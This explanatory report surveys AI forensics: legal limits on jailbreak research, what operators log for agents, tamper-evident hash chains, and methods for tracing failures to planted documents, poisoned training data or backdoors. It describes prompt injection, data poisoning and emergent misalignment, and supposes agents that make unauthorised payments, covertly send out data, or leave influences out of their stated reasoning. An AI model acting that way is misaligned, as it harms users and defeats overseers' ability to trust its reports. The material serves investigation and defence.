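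MLCommons could release more without giving up its main aims. The risk of misuse depends on the hazard, and training on a prompt does little harm once the organiser has retired it. MLCommons could therefore publish retired requests about defamation or copyright, with the models' responses and the human labels, so that outsiders can examine the judge at little risk. The jailbreak wording around those requests should stay private, because the same wording could be used with a request about weapons.

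### Legal limits on testing and publishing

Researchers who test someone else's deployed system may be breaking the law. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to eight kinds of attack. They assumed the researcher was a legitimate user of a paid service with terms like Google's. At the time, federal appeals courts were split four to three over what counts as exceeding authorised access, and the majority treated a breach of the terms of service as enough.

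Evasion attacks looked safe under either reading. Model stealing and model inversion might be violations where courts took the broad view, since the terms prohibited reverse engineering. Poisoning probably counted as damage everywhere, a firmer conclusion than the 2018 paper reached. The 2020 analysis doesn't cover jailbreaks. As in evasion, a jailbreaker only changes the query, but evasion looked safe under the broad view because the assumed terms didn't forbid it. A provider can easily write terms that forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, and jailbreaks might then be violations under that view.

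In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took the narrower view, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted, but left open whether contract terms can ever determine what a user may access. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the statute. A company can still sue a researcher for breach of contract or close the researcher's account.

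A safe harbour would protect researchers who follow agreed rules, such as not harming real users. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for such protections and a shared system for reporting flaws. Longpre said in a talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, that no legal safe harbour existed for research on most AI flaws, although OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to offer rewards for some reports. People who found a flaw tended to keep quiet, email one company, or post it on social media. The lack of protection therefore encourages some people to disclose too little and others too much. AI Frontiers found that, as of August 2026, researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

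Developers can also block publication of some results. MLCommons gives them a practice test and notifies them that it will include their systems, and its policy sets out when they may decline publication. For version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark, they had 14 days' notice. All eight models were open-weight, so a developer could decline only if the model's licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Terms of service may be a bigger obstacle when MLCommons adds closed models.

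If the weakest models withdraw, the published average will make the market look safer than it is. Suppose five models give unsafe responses 5% of the time and five others do so 30% of the time. The average is 17.5%, but if three of the weaker models withdraw, it falls to about 12%. Naming the models that withdrew would at least let buyers ask why.

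## What should an AI system record so that a failure can be investigated?

For every action an AI system takes, its operator should keep the exact input the model received, the model's version and settings, the action and its result, and any human approval. Some of these records should come from a separate system that the AI system's own software can't alter. Investigators need records like these to work out why a particular failure happened, because a benchmark can only measure how often a model fails under attack.

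Investigators use the term "forensic readiness" for having trustworthy evidence in place before an incident. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for it in 2018 but didn't settle which events to log. Several papers from 2026 give more detailed answers, but these have barely been tested on real incidents.

### Why server logs fall short

For each request, an ordinary web server records the time, the sender's address, the page requested and whether the request succeeded. An engineer can often reproduce a failure in conventional software by sending the recorded request to the same version of the program, but an AI system may produce a different result from the same request.

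In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects a language model to a user's messages, files and email. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action, and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. When they repeated a request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of things to check regularly. An investigator who looked only for scheduled jobs might have concluded that the assistant had ignored the request.

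The variation had three sources. The model generates its words partly at random, the software builds the model's input from notes and files that keep changing, and outside services don't always return the same answer. The ordinary parts of the system (configuration files, stored credentials and directory layout) came out the same every time.

Many systems also fetch documents and add them to the user's question before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose an attacker plants a false instruction in one of those documents and an employee removes it the next morning. An investigator who repeats the question that afternoon gets a harmless answer and can't tell why from a log that holds only the question.

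In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) also warn that a provider may silently update or retire a hosted model between the incident and the investigation. They give no figures for how often this happens, but Rando and colleagues raise the same problem for repeating safety tests.

### How AI forensics developed

"AI forensics" here means investigating AI systems, not using AI to help detectives. In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) gave the first working definition of the field as the scientific and legal methods for collecting, analyzing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. They wanted investigators to be able to say what sequence of events led to a failure, whether someone caused it maliciously, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have prevented it.

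Baggili and Behzadan sorted the evidence by the part of the system it comes from. Some comes from training, such as the dataset and the history of changes to it. Other evidence comes from the hardware and operating software, or from the application around the model, including its usage logs. The rest comes from the model itself, which someone may have replaced or tampered with before it reached the user.

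This scheme predates agents that read email and move money. Dehghantanha and Homayoun object that it barely covers document stores, tool calls and the software that serves a model to its users. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) object that it covers only systems that failed, which leaves out systems that worked as designed but were used by a criminal. This distinction is hard to apply to a jailbreak, because the model does what its user wants and fails only by its developer's standards.

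For several years, research in this field covered one product at a time. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results on OpenClaw with earlier studies of the ChatGPT mobile app and of AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents. They sorted the evidence into five groups: the agent's reasoning, configuration, accumulated knowledge, communications and actions. Everything found in the two earlier studies fitted into these groups. However, the AutoGen study had recovered no reasoning and no structured records of tool calls. Gruber and Hilgert attributed this partly to the study's method, which did not look for either as evidence, and partly to AutoGen's developers having retired its runtime logging.

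### What each investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise the field by what an investigator can access. An investigator with white-box access has the model's internals and training data. One with grey-box access has records of its deployment, such as logs, prompts and tool calls. One with black-box access has only the model's inputs and outputs. The same terms describe an attacker's access, but an attacker may have white-box access to a model when the investigator has only black-box access.

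One example is a financial advice firm that uses another company's model as an assistant. The assistant can look up documents, read customers' histories and carry out transactions after automatic policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and then makes an unauthorised transaction.

| Investigator | Access | Evidence it can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Advice firm (the operator) | Grey-box | Serving logs, prompts, customer histories, stored documents, tool calls, results of policy checks |
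| Model provider | White-box | The model's weights (its learned parameters), fine-tuning data and training configuration |
| Regulator | Black-box | Reported outputs and version names, plus whatever the other two hand over |

In this story, someone poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model, and only the provider can establish that. The firm can show that its policy checks ran as configured and that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can show a pattern of harmful advice but can't identify the cause, and it learns that the provider has already updated the model.

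The example is invented, and a different cause would change who holds the best evidence. If an attacker had hidden an instruction in one of the firm's documents, the firm's own records would matter most, and the provider's training data would not help explain the failure. In practice, investigators also have less complete access than the table suggests. They may have the logs but not the operator's standing instructions to the model, or the weights but not the training data.

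### What disappears first

Conventional investigators collect the evidence that will vanish soonest before they turn to anything more durable, so they copy a computer's memory before its disk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, from the most short-lived evidence to the most stable:

| Layer | What it holds | Chance of recovering it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | The model's calculations in progress on specialised chips | Very low unless the operator installed monitoring beforehand |
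| 2. Assembled context | Everything the model received as input for one request | Usually gone with the request unless the operator logged it |
| 3. Traffic in transit | Requests, responses and outgoing tool calls | Good only if a capture was already running |
| 4. Host memory | The working state of the agent and serving software | Possible in principle, but few tools can interpret it |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and which model handled them | Good if logging was on |
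| 6. Document store | Retrieved documents and the index used to find them | Good, but the contents keep changing |
| 7. Agent traces and memory | Past actions and accumulated notes | Good if the software records them |
| 8. Weights and checkpoints | The trained model and saved earlier versions | Good for whoever holds the model |
| 9. Training data and history | The data and process that produced the model | Good for the developer, poor for anyone else |

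The order is only a guide, because each product has its own settings for deleting data. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when its logger next starts. It keeps a full transcript of each conversation, and deleting a session only renames the transcript file. But its register of jobs delegated to other agents may, by default, lose each job's entry 60 minutes after the job was created. That register belongs to layer 7, so its entries can disappear before the logs in layer 5.

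Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that, because of this order, the firm that first notices the harm and most needs an explanation often cannot find one alone. It can reach the short-lived evidence only if it had already arranged to save it. The most stable evidence is often the most useful for explaining what went wrong, but it usually belongs to the provider.

An operator can't make a model provider hand over training data after an accident, so it may be unable to investigate faults inside the model, such as a poisoned training set. Prompt injection is easier to investigate because the planted instruction is in the assembled context. Most operators could save that context, since it passes through their own software, and investigators would then have a record of what the model received.

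### The FALC catalogue

Evidence can also come from work done long before a system goes into use. The Forensic AI Life Cycle (FALC) lists where to look for it. Staeves and colleagues started from 20 existing descriptions of how organisations build AI systems and regrouped the steps into seven stages, based on the evidence each step leaves. They gave the stages no fixed order so that investigators wouldn't skip some of them by assuming the trouble began elsewhere.

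| Stage | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|
| Governance and quality assurance | Policies, risk assessments, audits, test results, monitoring, version history |
| Data acquisition | Raw data, access logs, purchase records |
| Data preparation | Cleaned and labelled data, processing programs |
| Model development | The trained model, checkpoints, training settings |
| Model integration | Input checks, prompt templates, connections to tools, output filters |
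| Deployment | Packaged software, deployment programs, hosting agreements |
| Use | Inputs, outputs, tool calls, logs, billing records |

Staeves and colleagues then considered whether existing forensic methods could answer likely questions from this evidence. These methods can establish what an agent did, or whether someone swapped the model during deployment, but linking an agent's action to the input that caused it requires new techniques. The researchers therefore advise investigators to begin with ordinary documents such as audits and version histories, and to examine the model itself only as a last resort.

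They tested the catalogue using the public file on a 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car, which the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. All 30 pieces of AI-related evidence they found fitted the catalogue. Of these, 26 came from governance and quality assurance, one of which also counted as model integration, and four came from use. None came from the training data or the trained model, so the test provides little evidence of how well the catalogue works for the stages where AI investigations are hardest.

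### What current tools keep by default

OpenClaw's transcripts are unusually useful to an investigator because they record each tool call with its exact arguments and result, and any change of model during a conversation. A separate runtime log records when tools start and finish. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript, but an investigator can compare the two only until OpenClaw deletes the log.

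The main gap in OpenClaw's records is the assembled context, which it builds afresh for each request and doesn't save. Gruber and Hilgert could recover some earlier versions of the files that went into the context, because the transcript includes what the agent read and wrote. Edits that a user made directly to those files weren't recorded this way. OpenClaw also doesn't reliably record which tools were available to the model at a given moment.

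Programs that run a language model on a personal computer vary even more in what they record. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, gave ten prompts to each of three such programs, in versions from August 2025, and examined the disk after a normal shutdown. LM Studio had kept all ten prompts and all ten responses, with their times and the model's name. Ollama had kept every prompt typed at its command line but none of the responses. When used interactively, llama.cpp left no prompts on disk, so an investigator would have had to copy the computer's memory while it was running.

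Ollama's prompt history also leaves out anything that other programs send to Ollama, so a company that builds a product on it would not find its product's prompts in that file. The server log may contain the full text, but only if someone has switched on detailed logging.

Ollama keeps a list of the files that make up each model, with a digital fingerprint for each file. Murtuza notes that an investigator can use these to confirm exactly which model is on the machine. A customer of a hosted model has no comparable list of files and fingerprints to check.

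### What to record for each action

The record of the financial assistant's unauthorised transaction would need at least the following fields. The list combines the evidence that Dehghantanha and Homayoun want investigators to collect, the gaps in OpenClaw, and the sample log entries for an email-sending agent in Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026).

| Field | What to keep | Why an investigator needs it |
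|---|---|---|
| Time | When the request, action and result occurred | To put events in order |
| Identity | The agent, its software version and the account it acted for | To tell the agent's actions from a person's |
| Shared reference number | One identifier for the action in every system it touches | To match entries in different logs |
| Model version | The provider's most exact version name, or a fingerprint of the model file | To test the right model |
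| Settings | Randomness settings, available tools, permissions and filters | To know what the system could have done |
| Full context | Everything the model received, including standing instructions and saved notes | To find what prompted the action |
| Retrieved text | Each passage, with its source and document version | To detect a planted or outdated document |
| Tool call | The tool and its exact arguments, such as the payee and amount | To know what the agent tried to do |
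| Result | What the tool returned, including errors | To know whether the attempt succeeded |
| Approval | Who approved the action, when, and with which arguments | To check whether anyone authorised this transaction |

These entries, arranged in time order, form a trace. The exact arguments of each action, such as a payment's amount and recipient, are easy to overlook. A log entry reading "payment made, approved by user" wouldn't show that the customer approved $50 and the agent sent $5,000. Zhao found that a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, included the requested action in its seven minimum audit fields but left out the action's arguments.

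Other standards were also unfinished in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A draft documentation template from NIST covered datasets and models but left whole systems to future work, so it had no set place to record the approval steps or policy checks around a model.

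An operator might also want to save the model's reasoning, the text that some models produce before they answer. It can help explain why an agent chose a particular tool. But Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw could save only what the provider sent, and providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini sent summaries instead of the full text. They also cite research showing that models often leave out factors that influenced their answers. Investigators can therefore use the reasoning to find leads, but they need to check it against what the agent did.

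### Who should record an approval?

In Zhao's main example, a firm tells its clients that "a person approves every external email". The firm's agent emails documents. Its policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand, through a separate authorisation server that issues permissions.

Three systems hold records of one email. The authorisation server's record shows that a user approved the recipient and attachment. The agent's log shows the email going out three seconds later, and the mail gateway's record shows delivery one second after that. All three records give the same recipient and attachment fingerprint.

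For another email, the agent's log shows that the user confirmed it in the chat window, but the authorisation server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim. The confirmation shows only that the agent's own software registered a click under the user's account.

A third email also has no recorded approval, but the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. An auditor can't tell whether the email broke the policy, because the missing log may have contained an approval. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separate from any finding about the email.

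The emails are invented, and no agent was run to produce the records. The example still shows why an operator should record approvals outside the agent's software. Even a perfect approval record can't show whether the person understood what they were approving.

### How to make changes visible

Investigators also have to show that nobody altered the records later. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash. With a good function such as SHA-256, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

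A digital signature shows who vouched for a hash. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A timestamp from an outside service can show that the hash existed by a certain date.

Hashes and signatures suit files that stay the same, such as a model's weights. For anything that changes, such as a document store, the operator first has to take a snapshot (a copy of its state at a known time), then hash and sign it. A snapshot taken after an incident may differ from what the agent read, which is another reason to save the retrieved text with each action.

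A log grows all the time, so each record needs a link to the one before it. A hash chain does this by calculating each new hash from the previous hash and the new record:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous record, and H is the hash function.

Suppose the financial assistant makes three payments, of $200, $500 and $100. To keep the arithmetic simple, let H multiply the previous hash by 31, add the amount, and keep the last three digits. The starting value is 7.

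| Record | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1: $200 | 31 × 7 + 200 = 417 | 417 |
| 2: $500 | 31 × 417 + 500 = 13,427 | 427 |
| 3: $100 | 31 × 427 + 100 = 13,337 | 337 |

Suppose someone changes the second payment from $500 to $50. An investigator who recalculates its hash gets 31 × 417 + 50 = 12,977, and the last three digits, 977, don't match the stored 427. If the forger replaces 427 with 977, the third record no longer matches, because its hash comes out as 387 instead of the stored 337. Removing the second record also causes a mismatch, because the third hash then comes out as 027.

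The forger can also replace the last hash, and the altered chain will then pass every internal check. Investigators can detect this only if they have a copy of the original final hash, 337, stored where the forger can't reach it. They can also use that copy to detect whether anyone has removed records from the end, which otherwise leaves a shorter but valid chain.

This toy function would not work in practice, since a payment of $1,500 gives the same hash as one of $500. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a working system that uses SHA-256 to record an agent's login attempts and tool decisions. The system numbers its records, finds the first break in the chain, and lets the operator deposit the latest hash with an outside service.

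The operator can also delete sensitive content without breaking the chain. Each record's hash covers a fingerprint of the content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase a customer's messages and still prove that a decision took place. An investigator then loses any explanation the messages would have provided.

### What a hash chain can't show

A hash chain protects existing records, but it can't show that they were true when written or that the software recorded everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another such system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

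Zhao proves that an auditor can't tell from a log alone whether an action is missing from it. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails in a month and logs both. Now suppose it also sends a third, unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads nothing else must reach the same verdict on whether every email was approved, and that verdict will be wrong in one of them. Adding signatures and hashes doesn't help, because they would be identical too.

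Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The chain couldn't detect them because it protects whatever the software writes, whether or not it is accurate. The outside log's result is encouraging, but the researchers chose the 28 cases, and a real agent might act in ways that the outside log doesn't cover.

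Operators can get an outside record by sending important actions through a system that the agent doesn't control. This could be the mail gateway for emails, or the bank's payment system for the financial assistant. An auditor then compares the outside record with the agent's log, looking for actions missing from the log and logged actions that never happened.

Comparing the two logs doesn't always show who took an action. In another part of Zhao's example, the agent's signed log lists three emails and the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person using the same account may have sent it. Giving the agent its own account would have removed this ambiguity. An action that bypasses the gateway would still leave no entry in either log.

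*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs the audit log, everyone else still has to trust the operator. A gateway managed by another department protects against a faulty agent, but a regulator who suspects the whole company needs a record kept by someone outside it.

### Running the events again

With a good trace, an investigator can try to replay the incident by giving the model the same input and watching what it does. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a faithful replay may depend on the model's version and settings, the random seed that determines its choices, the state of the document store and tools, and how the provider routed the request. Gruber and Hilgert fixed everything they could control and still couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically each time.

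An unsuccessful replay is weak evidence that the trace is wrong. If an assistant makes an unauthorised payment in 1% of runs under the original conditions, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent replays will never produce it. Running 300 replays reduces that chance to about 5%. A successful replay shows that the recorded input can lead to the payment, but something else may have caused it in the original run.

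An investigator can replay the software around the model more reliably than the model itself, by feeding the model's recorded outputs to a copy of that software that can't move real money. If the policy check should have stopped a $5,000 payment but lets it through again, the check is faulty, whatever led the model to request the payment. This test works only if the operator saved the exact tool call and the version of the policy in force at the time.

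### Proving which model was running

Replaying a failure on the wrong version of the model could mislead investigators. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model version attestation, a verifiable and dated link between a behaviour and the exact model and configuration that produced it. They include the state of the document store and the software serving the model, since a change in either can alter the answer.

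A customer using a hosted model currently has to rely on the version name the provider reports, and can't check whether the provider has changed the model behind that name. If a regulator tests "version 4" in June and gets safe answers, this doesn't show that "version 4" was safe in May.

The problem is easier when the operator holds the model. In 2019, Baggili and Behzadan recommended hashing the model's software as a more reliable check than a watermark, which someone might forge. A drone could record the hash of its vision model before each flight, and an investigator could compare it with the hash of the manufacturer's copy. The manufacturer would still need to ensure that the drone hashed the model it was about to run.

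Signing and timestamping an operator's record of an agent's session protects it from later changes, but if the model ran on a provider's computers, the record can contain only what the provider disclosed about it. *NovaFabric* (2026) discusses in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore, which developers use to show where software came from and how they built it. These tools expect a fixed series of steps, while an agent may branch, repeat itself or change course. *NovaFabric* applies their signing format to the full record of the session and adds a timestamp from an outside service.

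One company also cannot supply the whole attestation. In the financial example, the provider knows which model handled the request, and the advice firm knows which documents went into it. The provider could sign each response together with a hash of the model, the settings and the exact input it received, and the firm could store that signed statement with the rest of the trace. The hash would not reveal the model's weights, so the provider could protect its trade secrets.

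A signature would stop the provider from changing its account after an accident, but the firm would still have to trust that the provider had named the right model. The provider would also need to keep the old model, because no one can rebuild a model from the hash that identifies it.

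## How do investigators trace a failure to its cause and repair it?

Investigators list the possible causes, use the system's records to rule some out, and test the rest by running the system again with one suspected cause removed. They run this test because records can show that two things happened together without showing that one caused the other. But often they can't run it, because it may require the original model, its training data, or both.

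### The possible causes

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list seven attacks or changes that can lead to an AI incident. They add an eighth possibility, that the model caused harm while working as built, without any attack. The table covers the main causes and adds faults in the surrounding software.

| Possible cause | Evidence that points to it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Training examples that share the pattern of the failure | A model trained without those examples fails just as often |
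| Corrupted document store | A false passage in the saved context, and an edit history that shows who added it | The answer stays the same without the passage |
| Prompt injection | An instruction in an email, web page or tool result that the user didn't write | The agent takes the same action without the instruction |
| Jailbreak or evasion attack | A user's message or image built to defeat the model | Ordinary inputs cause the same failure |
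| Substituted or updated model | A fingerprint or version name that differs from the approved one | The approved version fails just as often |
| Fault in surrounding software | A harmless model output followed by a harmful action, or a policy check that let through what it should have blocked | The software handled the model's output as designed |
| No attack | The failure recurs with clean inputs, the approved model and working software | One of the causes above explains the failure |

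The last row depends on how thoroughly the investigator has checked the others. For example, an operator that can't see its provider's training data can't rule out an attack on the system.

Backdoors and prompt injections can look alike from outside. An attacker who poisons training data can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Deleting the trigger stops the failure, but so does deleting an injected prompt. Giving the same input to a clean copy of the model helps to distinguish them, because an injected instruction may well work on the clean copy too, while a backdoor trigger should have no effect on it.

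A failure can also have several causes. If the financial assistant followed a hidden instruction to send $5,000 and a faulty policy check let the payment through, removing the instruction or fixing the check would have prevented the loss. The operator needs to find both causes, because the next attacker could use a different instruction to get a payment through the same faulty check.

### Did the AI system do it?

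Schneider and Breitinger asked in 2023 whether investigators could establish that an AI system had caused an event and, if so, what had triggered its action. This is a practical question for agents because they often work through their users' accounts, so a bank statement looks the same whether the agent or the user made the payment.

Gruber and Hilgert describe how an investigator could trace a harmful action by the personal assistant OpenClaw to its cause. In OpenClaw's transcript, each tool call shares an identifier with its result. The investigator finds the call that caused the harm and works backwards through the transcript to whatever prompted it, which might be a user's message, a saved note or a scheduled job. The investigator then puts the action into one of four classes: the user ordered it, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous request, the agent started it without being asked,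 or the evidence is inconclusive.

When OpenClaw's main agent starts a second agent to do part of a job, the second agent's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the "user". An investigator who read only that transcript could blame a person for instructions the main agent wrote. The main agent's transcript contains the call that started the second agent, so the investigator needs both transcripts.

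The user may also not have seen everything the agent did. With some models, OpenClaw displays only the final answer, not the tool calls or reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert warn that an assistant could complete a harmless task while secretly sending data elsewhere. Therefore, even if the full transcript on disk records an action, the user may not have known about it.

After an incident, the agent's configuration on disk may include changes made by the attacker. MITRE (2026), a non-profit organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, found that changing an agent's configuration was a common technique in the OpenClaw cases it investigated, along with prompt injection and the misuse of tools. OpenClaw keeps backup copies of its main configuration file, so an investigator can use the last copy saved before the incident to approximate the settings in force at the time. Comparing successive copies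 shows what changed.

Gruber and Hilgert worked out these steps by using one version of OpenClaw on Linux under controlled conditions. They examined only the disk, not memory or network traffic, and did not measure how often an investigator who followed the steps would reach the right answer.

### From correlation to cause

Suppose the logs show that the financial assistant retrieved the same document every time before it recommended the fraudulent product. The document may have caused the recommendations, but the logs would look much the same if the document were harmless, because the assistant would retrieve a document about the product whenever a client asked about it.

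The investigator can test this by replaying the recorded requests with the document and without it. Because the model's behaviour varies from run to run, each version needs many replays. Let r₁ be the failure rate with the document and r₀ the rate without it. If nothing else differs between the two sets of replays, the share of failures that would not have happened without the document is at least:

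(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

If the assistant recommends the product in 30 of 100 replays with the document and 2 of 100 without it, the share of recommendations attributable to the document is 28/30, or about 93%. If the count without the document is 25 instead, the share falls to 5/30, or about 17%, and the investigator should look for another cause. More replays would reduce the uncertainty from chance in both shares.

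Some suspected causes are much easier to remove than others. An operator can delete a passage from a saved context in seconds. Switching back to an earlier model is possible only if somebody kept it, and removing a set of training examples means retraining the model or approximating the result. Investigators therefore have good reason to test the inputs first, then the software, and the training data last.

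### Why a model's stated reasoning can mislead

An agent's saved reasoning may not show why it acted as it did, because models often leave out what influenced their answers. Even if the assistant wrote that it chose the fraudulent product because the client wanted a low-risk investment, a planted document it didn't mention may have determined the choice.

The reasoning can still suggest what to test. Gruber and Hilgert found that the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, were comprehensive and informative about OpenClaw's decisions. In this example, the investigator could change the client's stated risk preference to high and replay the request. If the assistant still recommends the same product, its stated reason doesn't explain the choice.

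An agent's later explanation of why it acted is even weaker evidence. The model writes that explanation when asked, from whatever is then in its context, without access to the calculations behind its earlier action.

### Tracing an answer to a text the model read

When a model has read dozens of documents, testing each by hand is slow. Context traceback automates this by searching everything the model read for the texts responsible for a harmful output. *TracLLM*, from June 2025, adapts existing methods for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to the output. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses the model's attention weights, which are numbers that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next one.

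In a typical test, described in *TracLLM* (2025), researchers took three collections of long documents, each with 200 document-question pairs, and inserted instructions into the documents telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. In another test, they planted false texts in a knowledge database and had the model answer each question from the 50 most relevant texts. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared in the output. Because they planted the texts themselves, they could check whether the traceback method found them.

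A real investigator doesn't know whether anyone planted a text. A method that ranks texts by influence puts one of them first even when every text is genuine and the model made a mistake. The top-ranked text is therefore only a possible cause, and the investigator still has to test it by removing it and replaying the request.

Investigators who remove retrieved texts one at a time can miss a planted group. Suppose two of 50 retrieved texts contain the same false claim. The model gives the false answer 90% of the time with both texts present, 85% with either one alone, and 2% with neither. Removing both lowers the rate by 88 points, but removing just one lowers it by only 5, so an investigator who tests each text separately could wrongly rule out both. Testing every combination is impractical because 50 texts form 1,225 pairs and many more groups of three or more, so investigators need a method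 that narrows the search.

The operator of an open-weight model can read its attention weights, but a customer of a hosted model normally can't. The customer could run the same text through an open model and see which passages influence it, but different passages may have influenced the hosted model.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

If a failure persists with a clean context and working software, investigators suspect the model and its training data. They may have to search millions of training examples, and poisoned examples have their effect as a group.

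Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, presented what they believed was the first solution for neural networks. Their tool needs the model, its full training data, and the input that caused the failure. It then works in rounds:

1. It groups the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters.
2. It makes the model "unlearn" one group, which approximates a model that never trained on it.
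3. If the failure still occurs, the attack didn't depend on that group, and the tool discards it.
4. It divides the remaining examples again and repeats the test until it can discard no more.

The tool tests possible causes by removing them through unlearning, which only approximates retraining. In experiments with image classifiers and malware detectors, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (precision), and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples (recall). An older method that scores each example separately stayed below 69% on both measures for a small image classifier, and on a larger dataset it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

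The same test can distinguish poisoning from other failures. An evasion attack or an ordinary mistake depends on the fine detail of the whole model, so unlearning any large group of examples tends to change the result. If the tool can't discard any group in the first round, it rules out poisoning. On each of five datasets, Shan and colleagues tested 100 inputs from each of four evasion attacks and 100 ordinary errors. The tool never classified any of them as poisoning.

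They also tested the tool against attackers who tried to evade it. One attacker added 10,000 modified examples to blur the boundary between poisoned and innocent data. This lowered the tool's precision only to 94.1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21.0%.

Shan and colleagues did not test the tool against an attacker who tries to frame an innocent data supplier. They acknowledge that an attacker might do this with a carefully designed failure, and recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it. The operator also needs trustworthy records of where each example came from, because the tool identifies only the data, not who supplied it.

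In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send the operator only updates, so the operator never sees the training data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) therefore trace a failure to participants instead of training examples in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. They prove that their method can accurately separate malicious participants from honest ones under a formal definition of poisoning, and test it on five datasets. Methods of this kind typically depend on updates that the operator saved during training.

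### What changed with language models

In *Beware What You Autocomplete* (July 2026), Gao, Quan and colleagues study models that complete programmers' code. An attacker publishes code with a hidden flaw, a company fine-tunes its model on that code, and the model then suggests the flaw to programmers. The paper assumes that the company kept the training files but not the gradients from training, which would take too much storage. Its tool, CodeTracer, uses a language model to describe the unsafe pattern in the bad suggestion. It then retrieves the training files with the most similar code and uses the language model to check whether each contains the same unsafe behaviour.

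Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on ten attacks and reported consistently high accuracy. Overall accuracy can mislead here because most of their attacks put only 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. A tool that flagged no files at all would be 99.98% accurate. One that found all 20 but also flagged 0.1% of the clean files would be wrong about 80 files, four times as many as it correctly identified. Gao and colleagues also measured wrongly flagged files and missed files separately, which is more informative.

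CodeTracer looks for resemblance and doesn't check whether the model would have made the same suggestion without a given file. An honest programmer may have made the same error by accident. CodeTracer also assumes that users report bad suggestions honestly and that a backdoor caused them, so a false report could cast suspicion on an innocent author. Retraining without the suspect files would better test whether they caused the suggestion, but it would take more computation.

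Gradients offer another route for anyone who holds the model and the data, because a computer can calculate new ones after training. A training example's gradient gives the direction in which learning from it would push the model. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, score each example by how closely its direction matches those of the model's harmful outputs:

score(z) = (1/m) × Σ g(z) · g(hⱼ)

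Here z is a training example, h₁ to hₘ are the harmful outputs, and g is a compressed form of the gradient. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose there is one harmful output, with gradient (2, 1). An example with gradient (1, 1) scores 2 + 1 = 3, so learning from it would push the model towards that output. An example with gradient (1, −2) scores 2 − 2 = 0, so learning from it would push the model neither towards that output nor away from it.

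Reddy and colleagues tried this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code against the harmful answers. When one example of each kind is picked at random, the insecure one has the higher score 86.5% of the time for a model based on Mistral and 60.4% of the time for one based on Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. The method detected a connection in both models, but for Qwen it would be a poor basis for accusing the supplier of any one example.

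Results are much better in easier cases. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and identified the harmful examples with nearly 100% precision. The harmful examples made up 5% of the data, 200 times the share in most of the CodeTracer tests. They were probably also easier to distinguish from the clean examples than insecure code is from matched secure code.

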